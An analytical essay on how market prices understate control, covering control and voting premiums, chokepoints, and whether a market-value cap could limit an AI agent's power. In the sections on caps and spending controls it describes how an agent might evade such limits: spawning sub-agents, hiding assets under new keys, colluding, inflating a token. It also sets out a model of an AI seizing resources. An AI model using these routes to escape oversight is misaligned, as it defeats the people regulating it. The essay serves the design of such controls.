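# When an asset's market price understates the power it gives: control premiums, chokepoints and limits set in money

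## What is the gap between price and control?

An asset's market price is what the next unit of it sells for between a willing buyer and a willing seller. Control is the power to decide what happens to the asset. More valuable assets usually give their owners more power, but the price can understate that power. A small block of shares may carry enough votes to run a large company, and a factory with modest sales may make a part that whole industries need. Either can sell for much less than the amount of money that depends on its owner's decisions.

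The gap between price and control matters to anyone who wants to limit power by limiting wealth. A market-value cap limits the total market value of everything an agent holds, where the agent could be a person, a company or an AI system that buys and sells on its own account. The cap is a simple and useful rule if price roughly tracks power, but it gives false reassurance if an agent can buy a great deal of power while staying under it.

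### What a market price measures

The *International Valuation Standards* (2024) define market value as the estimated amount for which an asset should change hands on a given date, between unrelated parties, after proper marketing, with both sides informed and neither under compulsion. The definition assumes a hypothetical buyer, "a willing buyer, not a particular willing buyer", so valuers must disregard any advantage that only one specific owner or purchaser could enjoy.

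The standards distinguish market value from investment value, which is what an asset is worth to a particular owner with particular objectives. A company with a market value of $1 billion might have a far higher investment value to one agent with unusual plans for it, but a market-value cap would count only the $1 billion. Market value reflects the most profitable use that is physically possible, legal and financially feasible, so it includes ordinary commercial advantages but excludes whatever an owner could gain by using the asset illegally.

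A market price also describes one unit at a time. In *Of the Origin and Use of Money*, a chapter of his 1776 book on the wealth of nations, Adam Smith observed that nothing is more useful than water, yet it buys almost nothing, while a diamond has hardly any use and buys a great deal. He called the two kinds of worth "value in use" and "value in exchange". Carl Menger, William Stanley Jevons and Léon Walras later resolved this puzzle by separating the total benefit of a good from the benefit of one more unit. Water is cheap because people already have plenty, so one more bucket adds little.

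Suppose a household would pay $1,000 for its first bucket of water in a day, $100 for a second, $20 for a third, $5 for a fourth and $1 for a fifth. If water sells at $1 a bucket, the household buys five and spends $5, although the five buckets are worth $1,126 to it. More generally, if v(k) is what the k-th unit is worth to a buyer who stops at n units, the price is close to v(n) and the buyer spends about n × v(n), while the total value is v(1) + v(2) + … + v(n). We can estimate v(n) from the price, but we can infer very little about the value of the early units.

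Losing one bucket therefore costs the household about what the price suggests. Losing all five costs it over two hundred times what it pays. Anyone who could cut off the whole supply would hold a threat that the price of a bucket does not reveal. (One would expect the only well in town to sell for a high price for exactly this reason, and sometimes such assets do. Why the price often fails to climb that far is a harder question.)

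An industry's sales can also understate how much the whole economy depends on it. Its sales share is its sales divided by the economy's total output. *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee, 2025) explains Hulten's theorem: under perfect competition, if an industry becomes 1% less efficient, total output falls by 1% times that industry's sales share. Nothing else about the industry affects the size of the fall, including how hard the industry is to replace. But the theorem covers only small changes. A large cut in supply can raise a good's price so much that its sales share rises during the shortage, as happened with oil in the 1970s. The share measured before the shortage then understates the damage.

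### Rights to profits and rights to decide

An ordinary share in a company gives its owner cash-flow rights and control rights. Cash-flow rights are a claim to part of the profits. Control rights are the power to decide what the company does, usually by voting on directors and major transactions. When every share has one vote, a shareholder with 10% of the profits also has 10% of the votes.

Companies and investors have several ways to break the link between a person's portion of the votes and their portion of the profits. A company can issue two classes of stock, one with more votes per share than the other. Levit, Malenko and Maug, in *The Voting Premium of Stock*, also mention share lending and synthetic shares, which are derivative contracts that mimic the returns on a stock.

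Two price differences give some evidence of what control is worth. The voting premium is the difference in price between a share with more votes and an otherwise equal share with fewer or none. Investors can observe it on any day when both classes trade. The control premium is the amount per share that a buyer pays above the ordinary share price for a stake that brings control. If a buyer pays $13 a share for a controlling block and the ordinary shares trade at $10 once the market knows about the deal, the control premium is $3 a share.

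Dyck and Zingales (2002), in *Private Benefits of Control*, give the standard explanation for why a buyer would pay the extra $3. The block earns its owner a portion of the profits, as any other shares would, plus gains that go only to whoever is in charge. Economists call these gains private benefits of control. The ordinary share price excludes them because it reflects only the profits that outside shareholders expect to receive under the new management, so the gap between the two prices is an estimate of the private benefits.

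Some of these benefits are perks or the pleasure of being in command, though Dyck and Zingales doubt that pleasure explains premiums of many millions of dollars. Self-dealing is more lucrative. A controlling shareholder can have the company sell its products at slightly below a fair price to another business that the same shareholder owns. Chicago Booth's *The Value of Control* describes an extreme case, in which insiders at Russian oil companies diverted a large fraction of the profits this way. More subtly, a controlling shareholder can learn of a good investment through the company and pursue it elsewhere. Small deviations from a fair price are hard to prove in court, so these gains stay private and researchers have to infer them from share prices.

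Control can also have drawbacks. A controlling shareholder has a lot of money tied up in one company, and may suffer in reputation or even face legal liability if the company fails. So Dyck and Zingales expect the measured value of control to be negative in some cases, particularly for companies in financial distress.

The voting premium is not the market's price for power, as Levit and colleagues' model shows.

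The voting premium depends on what a large shareholder would pay for one more share. A vote or holding is pivotal if switching its side would change the outcome, so once a shareholder has secured the result, one more share is not pivotal. Levit and colleagues find that the voting premium can then be zero even though the whole block is very valuable to its owner.

The control premium comes closer than the market price to measuring the power an owner gains, because buyers pay it for a whole block of shares, but it covers only what the buyer expects to gain. If a new owner closes a plant that supports a town, the town's loss is an externality, meaning a gain or loss that falls on someone who is not party to the sale. Bidders have no reason to pay more for a company because its owner could hurt a town, unless they can profit from that ability or want to use it for its own sake.

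For US estate tax, the Internal Revenue Service's *Valuation of stocks and bonds* (2012) normally values a listed share at the midpoint between the day's highest and lowest selling prices. For a controlling interest, however, the price of other lots "may have little relation to its true value". Under the same rule, a block so large that selling it would depress the market may be worth less than the quoted price implies.

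### Wealth and leverage

In *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations*, Smith wrote, "Wealth, as Mr. Hobbes says, is power," but he qualified the remark. A person who inherits a fortune does not inherit political or military power with it. The fortune may provide the means to acquire them, but the power it gives directly is purchasing power, and a thing's exchangeable value exactly equals the purchasing power it conveys. On Smith's account, a cap on market value therefore limits purchasing power very well, but it may not limit other kinds of power.

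Writers on AI safety have encountered a similar distinction. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats gaining money, energy or computing power as gaining power, insofar as these help an agent pursue any end it might have, but concedes that this idealizes a good deal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cites a formal definition from Turner and colleagues (2021), in which power is the future value an agent could attain, averaged over a specified range of possible goals, and not simply the amount of resources it holds.

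Leverage, the ability to change what others do by threatening them with a loss, is the kind of power most easily left out of prices. (In finance the word often means borrowing.) *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) describes how leverage works between countries. One country supplies another with an input and threatens to withhold it unless the other complies with a demand. The threat works if complying would hurt the target less than losing the input. Trade can benefit both countries and still leave one much more exposed, a point the paper credits to the economist Albert Hirschman, who in 1945 studied how Nazi Germany had built up economic leverage over its neighbors.

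A chokepoint is an input or position that many depend on and cannot soon replace. A large market share does not create one if buyers can easily switch. Clayton and colleagues argue that power rises steeply as a supplier nears complete control. A buyer threatened by a supplier with 95% of an input has almost no alternatives, but at 85% it has meaningful ones. They add that most threats are weak and most industries are not strategic, so cheap inputs that give great leverage are the exception.

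*A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026), a formal model by the same economists, locates a dominant country's power in its ability to coordinate threats across separate economic relationships. The model is about states, but part of its logic also applies to private owners. This creates a difficulty for a cap set in money, because leverage may not add up as simply as market value does. If two rival factories each make half the supply of a vital part and have separate owners, neither owner has much leverage, because customers of one can turn to the other (if it has spare capacity). A single owner of both could threaten to stop the entire supply.

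### Three holdings worth $1 billion each

Three imaginary holdings make the problem concrete. Each is worth $1 billion at market prices.

- **The index fund.** Its owner has $1 billion in a fund that holds small pieces of a very large number of companies.
- **The ten-vote stake.** Its owner has 10% of the equity of a $10 billion company, all in shares with ten votes each. Every other share has one vote, and both classes sell at the same price.
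- **The sole supplier.** Its owner has the whole of a company that is the only maker of a certain part. The part accounts for 1% of the costs of industries that sell $100 billion of goods a year.

In Smith's sense, these assets give equal power, at least if each owner can sell at the market price, since each would then have $1 billion to spend. The index fund is probably the easiest to sell, but it gives its owner almost no say over any one company, and the fund's manager usually casts the votes.

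The ten-vote stake gives its owner a tenth of one company's profits and a much larger portion of its votes. If those votes make up a majority, the owner can choose the directors and, within the law, steer a company worth ten times the stake.

The sole supplier's owner can stop deliveries to the industries that buy the part, despite having no vote in any of them. The harm would depend on how long customers' stocks last, how quickly someone else could start making the part, and the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another (near zero means hardly at all). Much of the $100 billion could be at risk unless customers have a good substitute, in which case stopping deliveries would do little harm.

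Of the three, the index fund very likely gives its holder the least power to change what other people do, though no single ranking holds for every purpose. A market-value cap of $1 billion still permits all three equally. It would also let an agent sell the index fund and buy the ten-vote stake, because the total would stay at $1 billion.

Two questions remain. How large does the gap between price and power get in practice, for votes and for vital inputs? Can a market-value cap still work with a gap that large, alone or with additional rules?

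## Why limit power by market value at all?

One way to limit an agent's power is to limit the resource it needs most. For an AI system, that is probably processing power (compute). Keep the Future Human, a set of proposals for controlling advanced AI, describes chips that run only a licensed amount of AI work before the user needs new permission.

A limit on how much of one resource an agent can hold helps, but the agent can get around it by trading. Suppose the rules let an agent hold at most 1,000 AI chips, worth $30,000 each, and it has that many plus $970 million in cash. It cannot buy another chip, but it can pay other companies to run its calculations, or hire several thousand engineers to do some of the work more chips would have done. An agent can also get around a limit on cash alone by keeping its wealth in chips or land and selling them when it needs money.

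Cryptocurrency makes these swaps very easy. In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, Marino and Juels (2025) regard acquiring cryptocurrency as "virtually indistinguishable" from acquiring resources in general, a capability that safety researchers commonly treat as dangerous.

The natural response is to limit the total. If an agent holds q₁ units of one asset at market price p₁, q₂ units of another at p₂, and so on, its holdings are worth

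W = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ.

A market-value cap is the rule W ≤ C, where C is an amount of money. The chips and cash in the example above add up to $1 billion, so if C is also $1 billion, the agent may add a chip only by giving up $30,000 of something else.

W should count assets without subtracting debts. An agent that has $1 billion and borrows $9 billion can hold $10 billion of assets while its net worth stays at $1 billion, so a cap on net worth would miss most of what it controls.

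A cap on the market value of an agent's assets is attractive because a regulator can apply it without knowing what the agent wants or how clever it is. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out that testing an advanced agent for catastrophic behavior in the real world could itself cause irreversible harm, and a cap requires no such test. There is also a decent argument that assets are the right thing to watch. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) compare a copied AI model without resources to DNA in a test tube. The copy can do nothing until it has compute to run on, so they think the danger it poses depends on the assets it controls.

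### When total wealth settles what an agent can get

Suppose everything is for sale at a posted price, and an agent's own trades do not move prices. The agent can then sell all its holdings, worth W, and buy any other collection of goods that costs no more than W. Two agents with the same W can obtain the same collections, whatever they held at first.

For any goal the agent might have, let V(W) be the best result on that goal that W can buy. V depends on W and on prices, but not on the mix of assets, and it never falls as W rises. Keeping W at or below C therefore keeps the agent's result at or below V(C). This is true for every goal, including goals the regulator never thought of. It also carries over to the definition of power by Turner and colleagues, which averages attainable value over many goals, because at given prices each value in the average depends only on W.

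This is the best case for the cap, and I think it is a strong one where its assumptions hold. It needs four conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | Evidence that tests it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price-taking | The agent can buy or sell any amount without moving the price | Premiums that buyers pay for controlling blocks of shares |
| Everything on sale | Anyone can buy any good, or a close substitute, at a posted price | Cases in which suppliers cut off a vital input |
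| No externalities | A sale and what follows from it neither help nor harm outsiders | Whether prices rise to reflect the harm an owner could do |
| No pivotal positions | No small holding decides a much larger outcome | The price of votes, and the size of stakes that control companies |

If an agent takes prices as given and everything is for sale, its wealth alone determines what it can obtain. But what it obtains could still harm others. For example, an agent could pay the posted price for a few shares that give it the deciding vote on who runs a company. So the argument also has to rule out externalities and pivotal positions.

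AI agents have already broken the price-taking condition on a small scale. Marino and Juels describe an agent called Terminal of Truths, whose crypto wallet contained a meme token, a cryptocurrency that trades mostly on jokes and publicity. By promoting the token, the agent raised its value to over $1 million. An agent that can do this could exceed a cap without buying anything, and it might be unable to sell its holdings for close to the quoted total.

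Two gaps remain even if all four conditions hold. The cap limits what an agent holds at one time, so an agent could earn $1 billion, spend it, and earn another $1 billion the next year. The argument also doesn't show where to set C. *b tax*, a draft paper about human fortunes, asks at what point private wealth starts to work like the power of a state. *If all invested dollars are managed by agents, will competition consolidate*, a LessWrong discussion, includes an argument that relative wealth is what matters, because a much richer party can influence laws, charge monopoly prices or eventually use force, even against people who are well off. If so, C should probably be a percentage of the economy's wealth rather than a fixed number of dollars.

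### Low-impact AI, an older approach

Earlier work in AI safety tried to limit an AI's effects directly. Arbital's encyclopedia-style article *Low impact* describes a hypothetical AI that avoids disasters by keeping all its side effects small, so its designers would not have to list every bad one. One version penalizes a plan in proportion to the distance between its expected outcome and the outcome if the AI did nothing.

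This can go wrong in strange ways. An AI told to cure cancer might kill enough people to keep the death rate where it was. Any small movement eventually rearranges the whole atmosphere, so an AI may already incur the maximum penalty for changing the weather, and deliberately causing a hurricane would add little to it. Arbital credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that if two AIs each stand ready to do the other's task, each can count its own impact as almost zero, because the other would have done the same work. Armstrong also made early suggestions for measuring impact, most of which did not survive criticism.

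A market-value cap avoids these puzzles because applying it requires only a list of holdings and a list of prices, with no guess about what would have happened otherwise. But W doesn't measure effects, so a cheap asset that could do enormous damage adds only its price to W.

### Flexible influence

A cap limits an agent's resources, but an agent might use modest resources far better than anyone else. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) considers when this would not matter. An unaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with what people want. The assumption is that, for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would "capture a similar amount of flexible influence". Flexible influence is influence, such as money, that its holder can later use for many different purposes.

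Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and 99 groups of humans control 1% each. If every group can do as well as the AI by copying its strategy, the AI should end up with about 1% of the influence. Under these assumptions, a cap that keeps an AI's share of resources small also keeps its share of influence small.

Wei Dai, replying to Christiano's post, doubted that people could copy so well. People make mistakes, and an AI that defers to its users' short-term wishes will go along with those mistakes. People may also fail to understand a complex strategy well enough to adopt it. Christiano replied that these wishes include broad ones, such as gaining flexible influence while staying in control, and that the AI systems helping people would know as much as unaligned ones about which resources are useful. But he conceded that people might hand their resources to an unaligned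 AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, and counted this as another way for the assumption to fail.

Dai's objection is real, but a regulator could partly answer it by setting a lower cap. If people use their resources half as well as an AI does, the AI's cap can be roughly halved.

A lower cap is much less effective against holdings that only one party can have. If an AI buys the only factory that makes a vital part, 99 human groups can copy the strategy only by building their own factories, which may take years. "Similarly sized" also needs a unit of measurement, and if the unit is market value, the AI with the factory counts as no larger than a group with the same amount invested in an index fund.

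Threats are also a difficulty for the copying argument, which works best when one side's loss is the other's gain. But an agent can threaten to destroy something that everyone values, and being able to destroy it too does not necessarily protect the other side. The party that cares less about the damage has an advantage in such bargaining, even when both sides are equally wealthy.

### What if power itself costs resources?

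Christiano's assumption is about how well agents use resources. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, models how an agent could turn resources into the power to take more. The model concerns a thought experiment in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips uses all the world's resources for them.

Gans starts from a "jungle" economy, an earlier model by Piccione and Rubinstein in which stronger agents simply take what weaker ones have. Humans have strengths from 0 to 1, and a human of strength s holds f(s) resources. The AI begins with no strength and no resources. It can reach strength y at a cost of c(y), a cost that rises faster and faster, and it can then take everything from everyone weaker. The amount left for paperclips is

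R(y) = ∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y).

At strength y, one more step up in strength brings in f(y) and costs c′(y), the slope of the cost curve. If f(s) is greater than c′(s) at every strength s, the AI keeps gaining strength until it has taken everything. It must also pay for each step out of what it has already taken, so the first step has to be free.

Suppose everyone has the same amount, so f(s) = 1 and total resources are 1. If c(y) = 0.4y², the slope of the cost curve is only 0.8 at y = 1, so the AI takes everything and has 0.6 left after spending 0.4 on strength. If c(y) = y², it stops at y = 0.5, where it takes half of all resources, spends 0.25 on strength and keeps 0.25. The AI's goal is the same in both cases, and only the cost of power differs.

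Gans does not study a cap, but one is easy to add to the second case. If the AI may hold at most 4% of all resources, it can reach a strength of 0.2, since 0.2² = 0.04. The cap stops the AI from overpowering most people, but still lets it dominate 20% of the population, because the first increases in strength require the fewest resources. Anything the AI then seized would put it over the cap, so someone stronger would have to enforce the rule.

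The model leaves out much of what could make a cap fail. It treats resources as a single good with no prices, so one holding cannot be more powerful than another of equal value. Gans also rules out coalitions and assumes that using power uses up no resources.

Gans's main conclusion is more optimistic than this arithmetic suggests. Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other, specialized AIs, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. The paperclip AI then has the same problem with its specialist that humans have with the paperclip AI. The specialist would be stronger and would want resources for its own purposes, leaving the paperclip AI with nothing, so the paperclip AI never switches it on. The paperclip AI would still create research AIs, because they have no power to take its resources.

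Gans acknowledges that the result no longer holds if an AI can improve itself directly while keeping its original goals. That is a serious weakness. An AI might also make copies of itself with the same goals, although Arbel and colleagues note that a copy of a model may not be the same agent.

Gans argues that if AIs do restrain themselves in this way, they can get resources only through voluntary trade, so their existence cannot make humans worse off. This claim is too strong, because voluntary trade can harm people who aren't part of it. Gans also suggests that bans on AIs owning property might be self-enforcing, because AIs could benefit more from the protection of property rights than from violating them.

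### Spending limits and AI-run companies

The controls that developers now build for AI agents mostly limit spending. Wang (2026), in *AESP*, describes a detailed example, the Agent Economic Sovereignty Protocol. It is software that sits between an AI agent and its owner's cryptocurrency. When the agent requests a payment, the software asks eight questions in a fixed order:

1. Is the amount within the limit for one transaction?
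2. Is it within permitted hours?
3. Is the recipient on the approved list?
4. Is the payment on an approved blockchain (the shared ledger that records it)?
5. Is the type of operation on the approved list?
6. If the owner wants to review first payments, has the agent already made a successful one under this policy?
7. Will the balance afterwards stay above a set minimum?
8. Will total spending stay within the daily, weekly and monthly budgets?

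An owner can set several policies for one agent. The software approves a payment if it passes all eight checks under any one policy, and otherwise sends the request to the owner. This protection works only if the agent has no other way to sign a payment.

These rules protect the owner from an agent that drains the account, and they seem well suited to that, but they do not stop an agent from becoming rich. The only check on holdings is a minimum balance, and there is no maximum. An agent with a budget of $10,000 a day could buy $10,000 of shares every day from an approved seller and own about $3.65 million worth after a year, even if the price never rose. The rules also don't limit its income, because the checks apply only to what it pays out.

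AESP also limits each asset separately and does not convert between assets, so there is no combined cap. This is a milder form of the one-resource problem. Digital Money Box's *Ethereum Proposal Targets Safer AI-Agent Wallets With Asset-Level Spending Limits* reports on a plan to have the asset itself enforce such limits, but that too would restrict what a holder may spend.

In AESP, a sub-agent's spending counts against the budget of the agent that created it, so an agent can't spend more by splitting up. A market-value cap on holdings would need the same rule. Otherwise, an agent at the limit could create ten more agents and let each hold $1 billion. Wang concedes that AESP does not detect collusion between separate agents.

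Arbel and colleagues address who counts as one agent. They propose "A-corps", companies that humans own and AIs run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. Every official act would carry a digital certificate, and a public registry would list the owners and what each AI may do. For example, an AI might be allowed to commit the company to obligations of up to $10,000 and to trade only certain kinds of asset. These limits restrict an AI's authority within the company but don't restrict the company's growth.

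Other proposals would give AIs more independence. Pearson reports in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* that President Milei of Argentina proposed in 2026 to let AI agents own and manage their own corporations. Xu (2026) wants agents to be economic peers of humans in *The Agent Economy*, with wallets and identities that do not depend on any human sponsor.

A brief search found no developed proposal to cap the total market value of an AI agent's holdings, though one may exist. *Capping AGI profits* proposes a limit on the profits from artificial general intelligence, which would cap income rather than holdings. Arbel and colleagues come closer. They consider the objection that A-corps could end up controlling much of the economy, and one possible response they mention is licenses that tie an A-corp's size to its record of trustworthiness. They do not say how to measure size, but market value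 would be one way.

Pearson examines the opposite rule, a minimum amount of capital that an agent must hold so that courts have something to seize. Even a minimum is hard to enforce, because balance sheets can omit large risks, as they did before the 2008 financial crisis, and an agent could operate through many companies or pay a person to open an account for it. A cap would probably be harder to enforce, because an agent near the cap has a reason to hide assets that it would have a reason to reveal under a minimum. Under Xu's design, it could hide them under a new identity, which takes only a new pair of cryptographic keys to create.

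## What do buyers pay for control?

The strongest argument for a market-value cap assumes that an agent can buy any amount of anything at the market price. Buyers of companies often can't, because they usually have to pay a control premium. If that premium were close to the value of everything the new owner could decide, a regulator could count it towards the cap, and controlling stakes would use up a suitably large part of an agent's allowance.

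Economists have measured the price of control in at least six ways, and their estimates range from zero to more than half of a company's value.

### Sales of controlling blocks

In January 1999 an investment company owned by Sami and Yuli Ofer bought 53% of Israel Corporation from the Eisenberg family for 508 shekels a share. After the announcement, ordinary shares traded at 363 shekels. Dyck and Zingales use this deal to explain their method. The control premium was 145 shekels, or 40% of the ordinary price. To express it as a percentage of the whole company's equity, they multiply by the size of the block:

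value of control = size of block × (block price − market price) ÷ market price

For Israel Corporation that is 0.53 × 40%, or about 21%. The market price in the formula is the one after the announcement.

Barclay and Holderness pioneered this method in 1989. According to a summary on SciSpace, a database of research papers, they studied 63 trades between 1978 and 1982, each involving at least 5% of the common stock of a company listed in New York. They attributed the premiums to private benefits that came with the votes.

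Dyck and Zingales applied the method to 412 sales in 39 countries between 1990 and 2000. They included only deals that raised the buyer's stake from below 20% of the shares to above it, and excluded those in which the law tied the block price to the market price. On average, control was worth 14% of equity when countries are weighted equally and 10% when deals are. The country averages ranged from −4% in Japan to 65% in Brazil. Ten countries were above 25%, while fourteen, including the United States and the United Kingdom, were at 3% or less.

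These figures are probably too low. When a buyer bargains well, the block price stays close to what the shares were worth under the old owner, but the market price may already have risen in anticipation of the new owner. The difference between the two prices then understates the private benefits of control. Correcting for this raises the US estimate from 1.8% to 3.5%.

Many of the blocks also gave their buyers only partial control. A block with more than half the votes sold for an extra 9.6% of the company's equity, other things being equal. Nicodano and Sembenelli (2004) argue that the block premium understates private benefits unless the block transfers full control.

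Financial distress lowers the premium by about 5.5 points, since a seller in trouble can't wait for a better price. That may help explain the negative figure for Japan, where most control sales in the sample involved distressed companies issuing new shares to a buyer.

### Two classes of share

Controlling blocks rarely change hands, so researchers more often measure the voting premium. Suppose a company's A shares have ten votes each and trade at $11.00, while its B shares have one vote and trade at $10.10. Both pay the same dividends. The nine extra votes cost $0.90, so one vote costs 10 cents and the cash-flow rights in either share cost $10. The A share's ten votes add $1 to that, which makes the voting premium 10%. The general formula is

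voting premium = (A price − B price) ÷ (B price − r × A price),

where r is the number of votes on a B share divided by the number on an A share, here 1/10. Many studies use the simpler ratio of the price difference to the B price, which gives 8.9% in this example.

Lease, McConnell and Mikkelson (1984), in *The Market Value of Differential Voting Rights in Closely Held Corporations*, restate the result of their earlier study of 30 companies between 1940 and 1978. At 26 of them, the shares with better voting rights sold for 5.4% more on average. At the other four, which also had voting preferred stock, the shares with better voting rights sold for 1.25% less.

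The 1984 paper examines six of the companies. Officers and directors held most of the voting power in each, and nobody had publicly attempted a takeover. The two classes still traded at different prices. Lease and colleagues checked whether the gap changed around important corporate events, but could not find its source. They also warn that equal prices do not prove control is worthless. Small investors may pay nothing for extra votes because they see almost no chance of anyone taking control from the existing majority, even if control is very valuable to that majority.

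More recent US data give a similar average. *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (Kim, Levit and Michaely, 2026) reports a mean voting premium of 5.1% from 1980 to 2022, based on the 114 companies with two classes of stock that had suitable prices and ownership records. The premium rose as companies aged. After adjustment for fixed differences between companies, it was 9.6 percentage points higher in the oldest quarter of the sample than in the youngest.

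Kim and colleagues think this is because founders become entrenched and take more private benefits over time. Share price reactions are consistent with this explanation. When companies up to 12 years old announced a switch to two classes of shares, their share prices rose an average of 2.9% more than expected, but the reaction was 3.5 percentage points lower for older companies. The sample for the voting premium is small, though, and the premium can also rise because investors expect a fight for control.

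Votes can cost far more elsewhere. *The Value of the Voting Right* (Zingales, 1994) found a voting premium of 82% on the Milan Stock Exchange, and a case study suggested that the private benefits of control in Italy could easily exceed 60% of the value of the non-voting equity.

*The value of corporate voting rights and control* (Nenova, 2003) compares 661 companies in 18 countries using 1997 prices. Its measure of the value of control adjusts for the chance of a takeover, the cost of holding a large block, and differences in dividends and ease of trading. A table of the results in McGraw Hill's *Voting Rights* gives 36.4% for Mexico, 29.4% for Italy, 2.0% for the United States and −5.0% for Finland. The table gives 28.9% for South Korea, but Nenova's own summary gives close to half of a company's market value.

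### Tender offers and takeovers

In a tender offer, a bidder publicly offers to buy shares from anyone who will sell. Some bidders offer more for voting shares than for non-voting shares. Suppose a company's non-voting shares trade at $10 and its voting shares at $11, and a bidder offers $14 for the voting shares. The ordinary voting premium is 10%, but the tender-offer premium is ($14 − $10) ÷ $10, or 40%.

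Levit, Malenko and Maug (2024), in *The Voting Premium*, reviewed 40 studies of what votes are worth. The premium for voting shares averaged 42.16% across five studies of tender offers and 22.68% across 23 studies of ordinary dual-class prices. The hope of receiving a tender offer might lead small investors to pay extra for voting shares, but multiplying the tender-offer premium by how often bidders made offers gives only about 6%, roughly a quarter of the ordinary premium. Levit and colleagues think much of the rest comes from large shareholders who want to influence votes at shareholder meetings without taking over the company.

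The premium in an ordinary takeover is a much worse measure of the price of control. Suppose a company has 100 million shares trading at $10, and a competitor offers $13 for all of them, a premium of $300 million. If the competitor expects to save $250 million by closing duplicate offices and combining purchasing, and to gain only $100 million in private benefits, most of the premium could be payment for the savings rather than for control.

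A change of control can make a company more valuable to all its shareholders, even without a full merger. Barclay and Holderness (1991), in *Negotiated Block Trades and Corporate Control*, found that when a large block changed hands but nobody bought the whole company, the share price rose on average by 5.6% beyond what was otherwise expected. A third of the chief executives lost their jobs within a year. Every shareholder received that 5.6%, so it can't be a private benefit, and comparing the block price with the share price before the announcement would wrongly count it as one.

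### Votes for one meeting

An investor can copy a share's cash-flow rights with options. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike price, and a put option is the right to sell at a fixed price. Buying a call, selling a put with the same strike price and expiry date, and setting aside enough cash to pay the strike price gives the investor one share's worth of gains and losses at expiry. It does not give the investor any votes in the meantime. So

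value of the vote = share price − (call price − put price + present value of the strike price and of any dividends before expiry).

For example, suppose a share that pays no dividends trades at $100. An investor can create a synthetic share by buying a three-month call for $4.60, selling the matching put for $4.00 and setting aside $99.00, which will grow to the strike price in three months. The synthetic share costs $99.60, so three months of voting rights cost $0.40, or about 1.6% of the share price a year.

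Kalay, Karakas and Pant (2011), in *The Market Value of Corporate Votes*, developed this method and found that votes in US companies were worth a mean of 1.58% a year between 1996 and 2007. Their value rose around special meetings, close votes, mergers and campaigns by activist hedge funds. The method works for any company with suitable options, even if it has only one class of share and no block for sale.

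The price of a vote at a single meeting should also appear in the share price around the record date, which determines who may vote. If a share falls from $50.00 to $49.95 just after that date while the market stays flat, the vote was worth about 0.1% of the price. In *The Distribution of Voting Rights to Shareholders* (2022), Fos and Holderness found that share prices do fall at this point and trading volume surges, especially when the vote is controversial.

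They also found that 91% of the time, companies reveal the record date only after it has passed, although the New York Stock Exchange sells some investors advance information about it. An investor who doesn't know the date can hardly buy shares in time for it, so the price drop probably understates what some investors would pay for votes.

Borrowing shares is cheaper still. A borrower who holds a share on the record date can vote it and then give it back. The extra cost is

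(lending fee on the record date − usual fee) × share price × days ÷ 365,

with both fees stated as annual rates. If the fee on a $100 share doubles from 0.2% to 0.4% for one day, the extra cost of borrowing a million votes is about $550.

Even that may be too high. In *Vote Trading and Information Aggregation*, Christoffersen, Geczy and colleagues (2007) found an active market for votes in US share lending, where the average vote sold for zero. More votes traded at poorly performing companies, especially when the voting was close. They suggest that differences in information drive the trade, in which case lenders may be happy to let better-informed investors vote in their place.

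Shareholders may value their votes even when the price of a vote is zero. Aggarwal, Saffi and Sturgess, who also studied share lending, concluded that institutional investors value their votes and use them to influence how companies are run. Someone who tried to borrow half of a company's votes would probably have to pay much more than the average borrower, if enough shares were available at all.

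### What owners accept for giving up votes

The prices above come mostly from buyers. Hauser and Lauterbach (2000), in *The Value of Voting Rights to Majority Shareholders*, looked at what controlling shareholders received for surrendering votes. Between 1990 and 1996, 67 companies on the Tel Aviv exchange merged their two share classes into one with equal votes. Some gave free shares to the holders who lost their voting advantage. The price of votes is then

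portion of equity gained ÷ portion of votes lost.

In one illustration, a controlling group owns two shares with one vote each, and the public owns five shares with a fifth of a vote each. The group has two-thirds of the votes but two-sevenths of the equity. When the two share classes merge, every share gets one vote and the group receives one extra share as compensation, which leaves it with three-eighths of both the votes and the equity. The group loses 29 percentage points of the votes and gains 9 points of the equity, or about 0.3 points of equity for each point of votes lost.

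Votes cost less in the real deals, where the median price of 1% of the votes was about 0.1% of the company's equity. At that rate, half the votes would cost only 5% of the equity. But the controlling shareholders in the sample owned 71% of the equity on average, and many would therefore have kept a majority even after giving up some votes. The price per vote rose when they gave up more votes, as one would expect if they cared mainly about staying in control.

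A more recent method estimates the private benefits of control from the discount that investors demand for lacking it. US courts often value minority stakes in private companies, mainly in tax cases. In 106 such valuations from cases decided between 1990 and 2021, the average discount was 16.72%. At that discount, a share worth $100 with control is worth $83.28 without it, so the premium for control is 20.08% of the lower price. The method covers private companies, which the other methods mostly leave out. But a discount set by a judge is weaker evidence than a price someone paid, and taxpayers have a reason to argue for a large discount.

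### Why do the estimates differ so much?

Levit and colleagues' averages, each a percentage of the share price, are far apart.

| Method | Prices compared | Average | Studies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dual-class tender offers | Bid for high-vote shares, market price of low-vote shares | 42.16% | 5 |
| Dual-class prices | Market prices of high-vote and low-vote shares | 22.68% | 23 |
| Block sales | Block price, market price after the announcement | 20.27% | 6 |
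| Record dates | Share price before and after the date | 0.75% | 2 |
| Options | Share and synthetic share | 0.20% | 5 |
| Share lending | Fees around the record date and at other times | 0.02% | 3 |

Much of the gap arises because a share with extra votes keeps them for every future meeting, while a borrowed share may bring a vote at only one, and most options expire within months. Suppose the votes on a $100 share are worth $1.58 a year, as Kalay and colleagues' average implies. Discounted at 7% a year, that income is worth $22.57 if it lasts forever, almost exactly the average for dual-class prices. The close match is partly luck, because the dual-class premium in the United States is only about 5%, but the calculation shows how a small annual price can imply a large permanent one.

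The price of control also depends on how many votes are for sale. The price gap between dual-class shares reflects what someone would pay for one more vote, while the buyer of a block pays for many votes together.

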